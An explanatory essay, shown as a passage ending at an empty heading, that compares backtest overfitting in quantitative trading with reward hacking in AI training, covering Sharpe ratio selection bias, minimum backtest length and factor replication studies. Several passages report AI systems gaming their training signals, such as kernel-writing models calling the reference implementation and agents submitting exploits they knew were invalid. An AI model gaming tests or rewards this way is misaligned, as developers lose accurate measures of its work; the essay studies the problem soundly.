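# Backtest overfitting in quantitative trading, and what its safeguards offer against reward hacking in AI training

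## Backtests and training rewards as stand-ins for what is wanted

Backtest overfitting happens when someone searches historical market data for a profitable trading rule and finds one that fits chance patterns in that data. The rule performs very well on the past and then earns little or nothing. Quantitative traders, who invest using computed rules, have developed procedures for catching this. Reward hacking happens in AI training when a system earns a high score on its training signal by means that do not serve its developers' purpose.

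Backtest overfitting and reward hacking have a common source. Traders and AI developers can rarely optimize what they want, the true objective, so they optimize a number that stands in for it, the proxy. A trader's true objective is profit with real money after costs, and the proxy is performance in a simulation. An AI developer's true objective is for the model to actually complete a task or give a good answer, and the proxy is whatever score training increases.

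### Backtests and the Sharpe ratio

A backtest is a simulation of a trading strategy on historical market data. For each date, a program applies the strategy's rule to the prices known at the time and records the trades it would have made, then adds up the profits and losses. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) describes a popular rule: own a stock whenever its average price over a short recent period is above its average over a longer one. The rule doesn't specify the length of either period, so a researcher backtests many pairs of lengths and keeps the pair that did best. The data used to choose the pair are called in-sample, and data not used in the choice are called out-of-sample.

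"Did best" usually means "had the highest Sharpe ratio", which the CFA Institute's *Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio* calls the industry standard for measuring risk-adjusted return. The ratio is the mean return above the risk-free rate (what a safe government bill pays), divided by the standard deviation of returns. To state it per year, analysts multiply by the square root of the number of return periods in a year:

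SR = (μ / σ) × √q

Suppose a strategy earns on average 1% a month more than the government bill, with a monthly standard deviation of 4%. Its monthly Sharpe ratio is 0.25, and multiplying by √12 gives an annual ratio of about 0.87. Halving the standard deviation to 2%, with the same average return, would double the annual ratio to about 1.73.

Analysts can only estimate μ and σ from a limited run of returns. By the formula Bailey and colleagues use, four years of monthly data give the first strategy's ratio a standard error of about 0.5. A strategy whose true ratio is 0.87 could easily have an estimated ratio of 0.4 or 1.4. The standard deviation is also a poor measure of risk when returns have rare, very large losses. In *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd still regard the ratio as a practical tool, provided the analyst adjusts it for short samples, non-normal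 returns and the selection of the best of many strategies.

The simulation can also leave out parts of real trading, such as its costs. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a reproduction of TradingAgents, a trading system built from several language models, on five stocks over one year. The system's Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before trading costs and 0.22 after.

### Rewards in AI training

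Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. At each step, the system is in some state, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that sets the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards, often with later ones counted for less, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. When the system is a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, each action adds a fragment of text, and the reward often arrives only when the answer is complete. Training makes answers that scored well more likely, and the developers' intentions enter this process only through the reward.

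For many tasks no formula for a good answer exists, and human judgments are, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, expensive, noisy and hard to observe. Developers therefore train a reward model, a second network that predicts those judgments. People look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and the standard method, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, treats the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

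P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

A one-point lead means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead means an 88% chance. Training adjusts the network so that its scores make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The language model is then trained to earn high scores. These scores are two steps removed from the true objective, because the network only predicts people's choices, which are themselves a proxy for quality.

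Where a computer can check the answer, developers can skip the reward model. For programming tasks, they run the model's code against a test suite, a set of inputs with known correct outputs, and reward the model when the code passes. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, described such rule-based checks as resistant to manipulation. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company used them for mathematics and code, and avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found that models tend to hack them during large-scale reinforcement learning. But models can exploit tests too. *Kevin* (2025) describes training models to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, and checking the kernels' output against that of a reference implementation. The early, smaller models often just called the reference implementation. When a model could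 not write a correct kernel, these calls were probably the only answers that earned any reward, so training reinforced them.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimizing an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. The paper calls a proxy hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected return under the proxy while lowering it under the true reward. In its example, the owner of a cleaning robot cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, but the reward counts only the attic. A robot that cleans only the attic scores 1 and a robot that cleans only the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would value their work at 1 and 2 respectively. If the reward counts both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible,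 even though the kitchen is still missing.

That second case depends on the robot having only a few fixed policies to choose from. Skalse and colleagues prove that once the system may randomize freely among its actions, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, which makes it useless for training. Practically every real proxy is therefore hackable in principle. The risk in a given training run depends on whether the search will reach policies on which the proxy and the true objective disagree. In everyday use, "reward hacking" is a little broader than the formal definition and covers any high score earned by means that do not serve the true objective, whether or not true performance falls.

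### Four ways a proxy can fail

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people use it as a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms behind it in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

The simplest is regressional failure. The proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so whoever picks the highest score selects partly for the goal and partly for luck. Bailey and colleagues generated 1,000 days of prices as a pure random walk, in which there is nothing to predict, and then tried 8,800 versions of a rule that buys or sells on a certain day of each month. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) gives an AI example, in which developers tuned the instructions of a language model that graded other models' work. The grader agreed with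 human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories they had used for tuning, but 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 code repositories. The remaining repositories may have been harder to grade, which would explain some of the drop, but tuning on so few cases will always pick up some of their quirks.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest of the four to beat, because Bayesian statistics shows how to correct for it. Suppose the true Sharpe ratios of a family of strategies vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the backtest adds normally distributed error with the same standard deviation. The best estimate of the true ratio for a strategy that scored 1.0 is then 0.5. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors do little harm, but that errors with a heavy enough tail can make the very highest scores go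 with *worse* true outcomes.

Extremal failure occurs when optimization pushes into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Strategies that sell insurance against a stock market crash are an example. In calm years they collect a small premium almost every month and their returns barely vary, so a search for the highest Sharpe ratio will favor them. A single crash can then cost more than years of premiums brought in. Short tests can miss this risk. Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of trading with language models. They could check the length of tests on real market prices for 10 of the studies, and 8 of those had no continuous test as long as a year. Reward models have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues explain that strong optimization moves a language model toward kinds of answers that were scarce in the reward model's training data, where superficial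 features can dominate the score.

In causal failure, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but acting on the proxy breaks the correlation. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses wind measurements to site windmills and builds so many that they slow the wind. Similarly, the historical prices in a backtest don't reflect a large trader's own orders, but in the live market, heavy buying drives up the price before the trader has finished buying. For AI, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may come to reward length itself, and a language model trained against it then writes longer answers that contain no more information.

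The fourth mechanism, adversarial failure, requires another party with goals of its own. Bailey and colleagues describe a fraudulent manager who e-mails market forecasts to a large list of people. Each month he tells half of them that prices will rise and half that they will fall, then drops everyone who received the wrong forecast. If he starts with 10,240 names, after ten months ten people have seen ten correct predictions in a row and don't know about the forecasts sent to everyone else. In AI the other party can be the model under test. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left this case out because its models were too weak to manipulate a proxy actively, but warned that later models might do so, as they since have. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven frontier agents machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts and judged 57.1% of the runs to be reward hacking. The agents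 often submitted exploits that they had themselves identified as invalid.

### Luck and misspecification

For someone who has to decide whether to believe a score, a coarser division is more useful than these four. The gap between a score and the truth has two parts:

score = true value + misspecification + luck

Luck is the part of a proxy's error that would average out if the measurement were repeated on endless fresh data of the same kind. Misspecification is the systematic difference that would remain between what the proxy measures and what its user wants. The Sharpe ratio of 1.27 on random prices was all luck, and testing on a new stretch of random prices would reveal that. The TradingAgents figure of 0.43 before costs is misspecified, because a backtest that ignores costs will overstate profit however many years of data it uses.

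Regressional failure comes mostly from luck and the other three types mostly from misspecification, but there are exceptions. *Embedded Agency* illustrates regressional failure with a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. Measuring height more carefully would not help the team, because height is only part of ability. The e-mail fraud needs an adversary but works entirely by luck, and one more month of forecasts would probably expose it to half of the remaining victims. Luck can therefore be told from misspecification by whether fresh data would shrink the error, whatever mechanism caused it.

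The distinction matters because statistics can correct for luck but misses much of the other kind of error. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gencay (2026) planted a strategy that used future prices, and it passed every statistical correction he applied because its simulated profits really were consistent. Both kinds of error can also occur in one system. Some developers now train language models directly on trading profit, and *Trade-R1* (2026) warns that rewarding realized profit alone can produce policies that exploit volatility. Such a model learns to repeat some trades that were profitable only by luck, and to take risks its developers did not intend.

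A strategy or model with a winning score still needs checking before anyone trusts it with money or users. Xu and colleagues ask three questions of any backtest: what information the strategy could have had when it made each decision, why the researchers selected it over the alternatives, and how its actions produced the reported returns. Only the second question, about selection, is mainly about luck. All three apply to a trained model with little change: whether the model could see the answers, how many versions its developers tried before choosing this one, and what it did to earn its score.

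Trading and AI training differ in ways that mostly make the AI problem harder. A backtest uses a fixed record of past prices, which never reacts to the strategy being tested, and testing a strategy in live trading is slow and costs money. In AI training, the reward function scores a model's attempts repeatedly, and every score influences the next attempts, so the whole search can shift toward exploiting a small flaw in the grader.

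A trader also eventually sees the true profit, though this can take a long time. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs about 16 years of returns before its expected result is two standard errors above zero, and Gencay likewise concludes that confirming a moderate edge can take decades of data. Many AI tasks have no equivalent of realized profit, and a developer who waits to learn how good a model's answers really were may only collect more proxies, such as user ratings.

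## How choosing the best of many backtests inflates its score

An annual Sharpe ratio of 1 over a five-year backtest is fairly strong evidence of skill if the developer tested only that one strategy, because a worthless strategy would do as well only about 1.3% of the time. If the developer tested 45 unrelated worthless strategies, there is about a 44% chance that at least one would reach 1. An identical backtest is therefore much weaker evidence of skill when it is the best of 45 than when it is the only one tested.

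A trial is any candidate scored on the data the developer uses to pick the winner. Selection bias is the amount by which the winner's score overstates its worth because the developer picked it for that score. When no strategy has any skill, a fairly simple formula gives the average bias.

### The best of N worthless strategies

Suppose a researcher backtests N strategies whose true Sharpe ratios are all zero. The measured ratios will still differ from zero, because the average of a limited sample of noisy returns almost never equals the true average. With n returns of standard deviation σ, the average has a standard error of σ/√n. Dividing by σ gives the standard error of the Sharpe ratio, 1/√n. With q returns a year, annualizing multiplies this by √q to give √(q/n), which is 1/√y for a backtest of y years.

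So the measured annual ratios scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1 for a one-year backtest, 0.45 for five years and 0.32 for ten. Using daily instead of monthly returns doesn't reduce this scatter, because q and n rise by the same factor.

The next step is to find how far the highest of the N ratios will lie above zero. In units of that standard deviation, each ratio is a draw from the standard normal distribution. Φ(x) is the probability that such a draw falls below x, and its inverse Φ⁻¹(p) is the level below which a draw falls with probability p. Two levels matter here:

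a = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N)

b = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))

On average, one of the N draws exceeds a. Level b is higher, and a draw is e ≈ 2.718 times less likely to exceed it. For large N, the maximum of N independent draws approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right, whose location is a and whose scale is b − a. The mean of a Gumbel distribution is its location plus γ times its scale, where γ ≈ 0.5772 is the Euler–Mascheroni constant. The expected maximum is therefore a + γ(b − a), or, written out,

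K(N) = (1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))

expected best Sharpe ratio = K(N) / √(years)

Bailey and colleagues applied this result to backtests in their 2014 paper.

| Trials (N) | K(N), the expected best over 1 year | Expected best over 5 years | Expected best over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 1.03 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 1.73 | 1.22 |

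K(N) grows without limit, but slowly, because it always stays below √(2 ln N). Going from 1,000 trials to 10,000 adds only 0.6. *Finance Is Not Excused* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2021) concludes that no Sharpe ratio is high enough to rule out luck if the number of trials is unknown. It also rejects investment professionals' popular rule of thumb of halving a backtest's Sharpe ratio. After halving, the best of 10,000 worthless strategies tested over five years would still have a ratio of about 0.86, although its true ratio is zero.

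The formula assumes the trials are independent, but most searches try many variants of one idea. If every pair of strategies has the same correlation ρ, part of the luck is common to all of them and gives none an advantage. Only the rest affects which strategy is chosen, so the expected best score is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.75, selection bias is half the value in the table.

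The formula also assumes that no strategy has any skill. If some do, part of the winner's lead probably comes from skill, and subtracting K(N)/√(years) from its score can overcorrect. Pav (2026), in *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios*, simulated 60,000 searches that differed in the number of strategies, the length of the data and the spread of true skill, and tested how well various estimates ranked the winners by their true Sharpe ratios. The winners' raw Sharpe ratios had a rank correlation of 0.21 with their true ratios. Subtracting the expected maximum raised this to 0.62. The best method, at 0.76, was the James–Stein estimator, which pulls the winner's score toward the average of all the trials, and pulls harder when noise could explain most of the spread between them. Its advantage shrank when the strategies' returns were correlated, and at very high correlations the raw score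 did best.

### Minimum backtest length

The same formula shows how much data a search needs. Setting the expected best ratio equal to some level S and solving for the number of years gives what Bailey and colleagues call the minimum backtest length:

minimum backtest length = (K(N) / S)² < 2 ln(N) / S²

With 45 trials, Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/45) is 2.01 and Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(45e)) is 2.40, so K is 0.423 × 2.01 + 0.577 × 2.40, or about 2.24. On five years of data, the best of 45 independent worthless strategies therefore has an expected Sharpe ratio of 2.24/√5, or about 1. On two years of data, about seven trials are enough to reach the same ratio. Keeping the expected best ratio from exceeding 1 takes at least 6.4 years of data for 100 trials and about 15 years for 10,000. The simpler bound on the right is loose, giving 7.6 years for 45 trials where the full formula gives five.

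Few searches stay within these limits. A rule that buys on one day of the month and sells on a later one has 435 pairs of dates to choose from, as Bailey and López de Prado point out, although the pairs are far from independent. A strategy with seven yes-or-no settings has 128 versions.

Bailey and colleagues overstate the risk when they write that anyone who tries more than 45 configurations on five years of data is "almost guaranteed" to find a meaningless Sharpe ratio of 1. At 45 trials, the best Sharpe ratio is 1 on average across many searches, but the chance of reaching 1 in any single search passes 90% only at about 180 independent trials. A backtest of the minimum length can still mislead, because the best worthless strategy scores S on average at that length. Bailey and colleagues accordingly call the minimum length necessary but not sufficient for avoiding overfitting.

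### A seasonal rule fitted to random prices

Their demonstration on a random walk, where the best of 8,800 rules had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, imitates a common search by hedge funds for days of the month on which prices tend to move. Funds look for these patterns because large institutions rebalance their portfolios and invest new money on regular dates. Each rule specified the business day on which to enter the market, the number of days to stay in, the loss at which to get out, and whether to bet on rising or falling prices. The best rule bought on the 11th business day of each month and held for four days. A standard significance test, which does not account for the other 8,799 rules, gave a probability of under 1% that this rule's true Sharpe ratio was below zero.

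The 1,000 days of prices cover about four years. For 8,800 *independent* trials over that period, the formula gives an expected best ratio of about 1.9. The search's best of 1.27 is what the formula gives for about 100 independent trials. One run provides only a rough estimate of this number, but it makes sense that it is well below 8,800, because rules that enter a day apart or hold for a day longer make mostly the same trades. Even so, the search produced a ratio that many investors would take seriously.

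Bailey, Ger and colleagues, in *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance*, turned the demonstration into an online tool that also tests the winning rule on a second random price series. In one example, the Sharpe ratio fell from 1.59 to −0.18 on the second series. Over 400 runs, the winning rules' Sharpe ratios centered on 0.9 in-sample and zero out-of-sample. Half of those runs used ten years of daily prices and 55,000 versions of the rule, so a fairly long history did not prevent overfitting.

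### When the winner should lose money

If prices follow a random walk, the optimized strategy should earn nothing on new data, before trading costs. Bailey and colleagues show that it can lose money when gains in one period tend to reverse in the next. They list crowded trades, economic cycles and bursting bubbles as possible causes of these reversals.

One simulation starts with 1,000 random performance records and splits each into an in-sample half and an out-of-sample half. Over repeated runs, the record that did best in-sample had a Sharpe ratio of around 1.7 in the first half and around zero in the second. In a second version, each record is shifted so that its average return over both halves is exactly zero, which means that any record with a gain in the first half must have an equal loss in the second. If the records also have equal standard deviations, the best one in-sample is the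 worst one out-of-sample, and the harder the researcher optimizes, the larger the later loss.

No real market forces profits to add up to a fixed total, so this case mainly shows the mechanism. In a less artificial version, a strategy's cumulative profit *m* drifts back toward a long-run level, here set to zero:

m(t) = φ m(t−1) + random shock

Searching for the best backtest tends to select a strategy whose cumulative profit is far above its long-run level when the in-sample period ends. After T more steps, the expected excess is φ^T times its starting value. With φ = 0.995, half of the excess disappears in about 138 steps on average, and about 92% should disappear within 500.

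Without evidence that a particular strategy's gains reverse, the better default forecast for an overfitted rule is zero profit before costs and a loss after them. Bailey and colleagues go further, concluding that good backtest performance, without a correction for overfitting, indicates negative future results. Their argument supports this only for strategies whose profits reverse. Bailey and López de Prado note that strategy returns often have positive autocorrelation, meaning that good periods tend to follow good periods, which on its own would help a recent winner keep winning.

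### Trials that nobody reports

The N in the formula is the number of strategies the researcher tried, including any they didn't disclose. If they test 45, the best result has the same selection bias whether they report all 45 or only that one. Reporting all 45 lets readers correct for the bias, which they can't do from a single backtest. For instance, they can compute a deflated Sharpe ratio, which compares the best result with the highest score to expect by luck from that many trials.

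*VST* (2026) describes a search for trading signals in which AI agents produced 852 candidate portfolios and the developers selected 20. The developers compared the candidates' Sharpe ratios with the expected maximum for 852 trials with no skill, and 47 candidates beat it. If the trials were independent noise, fewer than one would beat it on average. The candidates were correlated, so the 47 are not 47 separate pieces of evidence, but because *VST* discloses the number of candidates, an outsider can at least see how wide the search was.

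Even an honest researcher can miscount the candidates they chose from. Xu and colleagues give the example of a language-model trader with four possible prompts and three memory settings, run five times in each combination. A researcher who picks the combination with the best average is choosing among 12 candidates, while one who picks the best single run is choosing among 60. Versions that the researcher dropped or revised after seeing their returns also count as candidates.

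If 45 researchers each test one idea on the same five years of data, and only the one with the best result publishes, the published Sharpe ratio is as inflated as if one researcher had run all 45 tests. This is true even if all of them are honest and none knows about the others' tests.

This is roughly how academic finance has searched for factors, which are characteristics or sources of risk that help explain why some stocks earn more than others. Harvey and Liu (2019), in *A Census of the Factor Zoo*, counted over 400 factors in top journals. They describe a "file drawer" effect, in which researchers usually drop a factor that proves insignificant because they expect few citations for it, so nobody can count the failures.

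An earlier paper, *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns* (Harvey, Liu and Zhu, 2014), estimated the missing number from reported results. Harvey and colleagues collected 316 factors and concluded that 71% of all the factors researchers had tried were missing, which implies about 1,100 attempts. They used t-statistics, and the t-statistic of a strategy's returns equals the annual Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years. By the formula for K, the highest t-statistic among 1,100 independent worthless factors should be about 3.3, well above the usual cutoff of 2. Harvey and colleagues recommended a cutoff above 3 and argued that most claimed findings in financial economics are probably false.

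The slow growth of K also limits how much luck can explain. Researchers would have to try more than 500 million independent worthless factors for the best one to have an expected t-statistic of 6, yet dozens of published factors exceed 6. In *The Limits of p-Hacking*, Chen (2019) calculated that if all the published factors were noise, 10,000 economists producing one factor a minute would have needed 15 million years to find them. In the final version (2021), 10,000 researchers producing eight factors a day would have needed hundreds of years. The figures differ so widely because they depend on how very rare events are modeled, but either one rules out luck as the whole explanation.

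*Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true* (2022) uses 29,000 accounting ratios that Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann had mined by computer without any theory. About a third had t-statistics above 2 or below -2, compared with about 5% expected from luck alone. If published research did at least as well as this mining, luck accounts for at most 0.05/0.33, or 15%, of its significant findings, and at least 85% are true.

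This is a good argument against the claim that most published factors are false, since missing a strict cutoff doesn't make a factor false. But "true" here only means that the average return was not zero. The published return can still be inflated, because journals select for high t-statistics. Harvey and Liu add that academic papers routinely ignore trading costs, so a real factor can still fail to make investors money.

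## How backtested strategies fared on later data and with real money

Researchers have compared thousands of backtests with the same strategies' later results, which were usually much worse, often by half or more. Selection bias explains part of the drop. A strategy with a real edge can also earn less because other investors copy it, markets change, or live trading has costs that the backtest left out. The cause matters because correcting a score for the number of trials doesn't account for competitors or costs.

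### Published predictors before and after publication

In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) used the gap between the end of a study's data and its publication, which averaged 56 months, to separate selection bias from competition by investors trading on the findings. Returns in that gap were not in the study's data, and few investors knew about its findings yet.

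McLean and Pontiff rebuilt 97 factors from 80 studies. For most of them, they simulated buying the fifth of stocks with the best predicted returns and selling short the worst fifth (borrowing the shares, selling them and buying them back later). Over the periods the original studies covered, these portfolios earned an average of 0.582% a month. They earned 26% less between the end of a study's data and its publication, and 58% less after publication.

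McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% drop as the most that selection bias can explain, because some traders probably heard of the findings early and began trading on them. That leaves at least 32 percentage points for the effect of publication. A general decline in such returns over the years doesn't explain the result, since returns after publication were still 53% lower when they compared each predictor with the others in the same month. Trading in the relevant stocks also increased after publication, as competition would predict. Trading costs can't explain the drop either, since the later returns come from the same simulation as the earlier ones. But returns held up best in illiquid and volatile stocks, where trading is expensive, so much of what remained would be hard to earn in practice.

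In *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021) attribute more of the decline in performance after publication to overfitting. They rebuilt 72 published factors, kept the 60 with an in-sample Sharpe ratio above 0.3, and found that the ratio fell by 43% on average after publication. Of the characteristics they tested as predictors of this decline, year of publication explained 30% of the variation between factors, with newer factors losing more. Either competition or overfitting could explain this pattern, because competitors may now react faster and newer factors may come from more intensive searches. Signs of overfitting, such as a complicated formula or results that depended on a few stocks, explained another 15%. Measures of how easily competitors could trade a factor explained almost none of the remaining variation.

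These results are compatible. If competition reduces most factors' performance by a similar proportion, it can cause much of the average decline but explain little of why some factors decline more than others.

### Bank products and the market at launch

Investment banks also sell rule-based strategies to pension funds and other institutions, usually on the basis of a backtest. Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez compared the backtests of 215 of these strategies, from 15 banks, with their live records. The backtests averaged 10.7 years and the live records 4.6 years. According to LeCompte's summary, *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products*, the median Sharpe ratio was 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 live. Only 18 strategies matched or beat their backtests, and 65 had negative live ratios.

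Some of those 65 were probably just unlucky. Over 4.6 years, a measured Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.47. If all 215 strategies had a true ratio of 0.31, about 54 would show a negative ratio by chance. If they all had a true ratio of 1.20, only about one strategy would. The live records are therefore strong evidence that the backtests were inflated as a group, but weak evidence about any single strategy.

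The sample probably understates the problem, because banks withdraw products that do badly. Risk.net's *Banks shelving alternative beta products at increasing pace* reports that the Sharpe ratios of retired strategies had fallen by 90% after launch, compared with 73% for the strategies in the Suhonen study. A portfolio of mediocre strategies can still do fairly well, because their gains and losses partly cancel. In a later study of 349 bank strategies, which LeCompte summarizes in *Alternative Beta Live*, the live Sharpe ratio from 2008 to 2017 was 0.88 for the whole group, but only 0.21 for the equity strategies.

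The 2008–2009 market crash might account for some of the 215 strategies' decline. When Suhonen and his coauthors compared only the last three years of each backtest with the first three live years, the median fall was still 62%. Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017) takes this as ruling out the crash as an explanation. However, 96 of the strategies went live between 2005 and 2009, so the shorter comparison still includes the crash for many of them.

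Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*, tested the role of market conditions more directly on 1,726 strategies from ten institutions. Liu works for an asset manager, which supplied the data. With every strategy scaled to 10% annual volatility, the average return fell from 4.1% in the last year of the backtest to 1.0% in the first live year. These returns are before trading costs, so costs don't explain any of the fall.

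Liu grouped the strategies by type, such as those that buy recent winners, and measured how well each type had been doing before a launch. Strategies launched after the weakest periods for their type improved by about 0.8 percentage points, while those launched after the strongest periods fell by roughly 3.5 to 4.5 points. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because a strong year raises the starting figure against which Liu measures later returns. For the same reason, a buyer who treats that year's return as a forecast will be disappointed.

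The backtests also gave buyers little help in choosing among strategies of the same type. Among strategies of the same type and launch year, an extra percentage point of backtested return was associated with only 0.14 points more live return, and with 0.03 points when Liu measured live returns relative to similar strategies. The number of similar products launched in the same year had no detectable effect on the average decline. That is some evidence against competition as the cause, but the number of launches is a poor measure of how much money was invested in the same trades.

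One of Liu's regressions doesn't support the argument about market conditions. When returns are measured relative to similar strategies, the coefficient on prior market strength is positive. The paper defines decline as live return minus backtested return, so a positive coefficient means a smaller decline after strong markets, but Liu interprets it as a larger one.

### More searching and larger shortfalls

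None of these comparisons includes the number of trials behind each backtest. Quantopian, a website where users wrote and tested trading algorithms, recorded that number. *All that glitters is not gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) studied 888 of its algorithms, each with at least six months of data from after its development. The more backtests a user had run, the further the algorithm's later performance fell short of its backtest.

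Competition and changing markets wouldn't obviously hurt an algorithm more because its author ran more backtests, so this finding is the most direct evidence of selection bias in these studies. It isn't conclusive, because users may run more backtests when an idea is complicated or isn't working. Two other findings also suggest selection bias, since a complicated rule usually has more settings to try. The most complex bank strategies lost about 30 percentage points more of their Sharpe ratio than the simplest, and Falck and colleagues found larger declines for factors that took more operations to calculate.

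Wiecki and colleagues also found that an algorithm's backtested Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in its later ratio. The backtests were poor predictors, but the later data were also too short for even a good predictor to explain much of the variation. A Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4, so if the algorithms' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, a perfect forecast of them would explain only 11% of the variation in six-month results.

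### Language-model traders over longer periods

*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) retested FinMem and FinAgent, two published systems in which a language model decides each day whether to buy, sell or hold a stock. It first repeated an earlier test on Tesla, Netflix, Amazon and Microsoft over six months from October 2022. FinMem's developers had reported a Sharpe ratio of 2.68 on Tesla, but Li and colleagues got 0.93 with GPT-4o-mini as the language model and 0.40 with GPT-4o.

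This gap might come from differences in the underlying model, in assumed costs or from randomness in the model's output. Competition and a changed market can't explain it, because the stock and the dates were the same. Even the reported 2.68 was weak evidence, because over half a year it corresponds to a t-statistic of only about 1.9.

Li and colleagues then extended the test to 2004–2024, or as much of that period as each stock's history covered. On Tesla, FinMem's Sharpe ratio was 0.64, against 0.63 for buying and holding. On Netflix it was 0.29, against 0.62. All four companies are famous partly because their stocks rose so much, which makes any strategy that buys them look better. The researchers therefore also drew stocks at random from lists that included companies later removed from the market. Across 91 of these stocks, the average Sharpe ratio was −0.25 for FinMem, 0.09 for FinAgent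 and 0.32 for buying and holding.

The results suggest that the original claims depended on a short period and a handful of stocks. Changing markets also affected performance, because the systems were too cautious when prices rose and took too much risk when they fell. These tests are still simulations, and the models may have memorized some of the market history, which would make even the results from the longer tests too favorable. Both language models date from 2024, so the test doesn't show how well current models would trade.

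### The dispute over published factors

Financial economists also disagree about how many published factors were ever real. Harvey, Liu and Zhu concluded that most were probably false, after allowing for the number of factors researchers had tried. Hou, Xue and Zhang (2020), in *Replicating Anomalies*, tested 452 factors and found that 65% had t-statistics below the usual cutoff of 1.96. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, concluded that most factors replicate. Alpha Architect's *Factors are global, respectable and repeatable* puts their replication rate at 82%, compared with 35% in more pessimistic work. Differences in method account for much of the gap.

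Many original studies of factors gave every stock equal weight, so their results depended heavily on microcaps, the smallest listed companies. Microcaps make up about 60% of American stocks by number but only 3% by value. Hou and colleagues instead weighted stocks by market value, and set the boundaries between their groups using only companies on the New York Stock Exchange, which tend to be larger. Over the original studies' own sample periods, 65% of factors failed this test, compared with 43% when stocks had equal weights and the boundaries were based on all the main exchanges. Later competition can't explain these failures, because they occurred in the original periods.

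The case for Hou and colleagues' value weighting is that investors can't put much money into microcaps, and trading them is expensive. But pure value weighting lets a few giant companies dominate a portfolio, so Jensen and colleagues compromised by capping the weight of the largest stocks. They also tested each factor's return after subtracting the part that came from exposure to the overall market, which helps factors that do well with little market risk.

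The failure rate also depends on the significance threshold. Raising it from 1.96 to 2.78, to allow for multiple testing, increases Hou and colleagues' failure rate from 65% to 82%. With a higher threshold, fewer false factors pass but more real ones fail, particularly those with small effects or short histories.

The third choice is the prior, an assumption about how large true effects usually are before looking at a particular factor's results. Jensen and colleagues start from the assumption that factors earn nothing on average, and estimate from all the data how widely the true returns vary. A simplified version shows the effect. Suppose that true returns are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation τ, and that a factor's measured return has standard error s. The estimate, after the prior has pulled it toward zero, then has this ratio to its remaining uncertainty:

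adjusted t = t × √(τ² / (τ² + s²))

If τ equals s, a factor's adjusted t-statistic reaches 1.96 when its ordinary one is 2.77, almost exactly Hou and colleagues' stricter threshold. The factor needs an ordinary t-statistic of 2.19 if τ is twice s, and 4.4 if τ is half of s. A standard multiple-testing correction makes the threshold stricter with every additional factor, whereas in the Bayesian model, additional factors that perform well increase the estimate of τ and make the others more credible. Jensen and colleagues also count evidence for one factor toward related factors and toward the same factor in other countries. Their data cover 153 factors and 93 countries.

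Journals mostly publish successes, so published factors could make τ look too large. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann mined 29,000 accounting ratios by computer, and about a third were significant even though no journal had selected them, which partly answers this concern.

McLean and Pontiff's results also count against the claim that most factors were luck. If half of their predictors had been worthless, with in-sample returns similar to the others', the average return should have fallen by at least half as soon as the original data ended. It fell by 26%. But their portfolios mostly weighted stocks equally, so this result doesn't answer the objection about microcaps.

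Jensen and colleagues and Chen and colleagues have the better case that most published factors were not pure luck, but this narrower claim doesn't mean the factors are profitable. LeCompte's *Re-examining Equity Factor Research Replicability* points out that Jensen and colleagues used returns before costs. Hou and colleagues' test is closer to the true objective for an investor with a lot of money.

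### How long a live record must be

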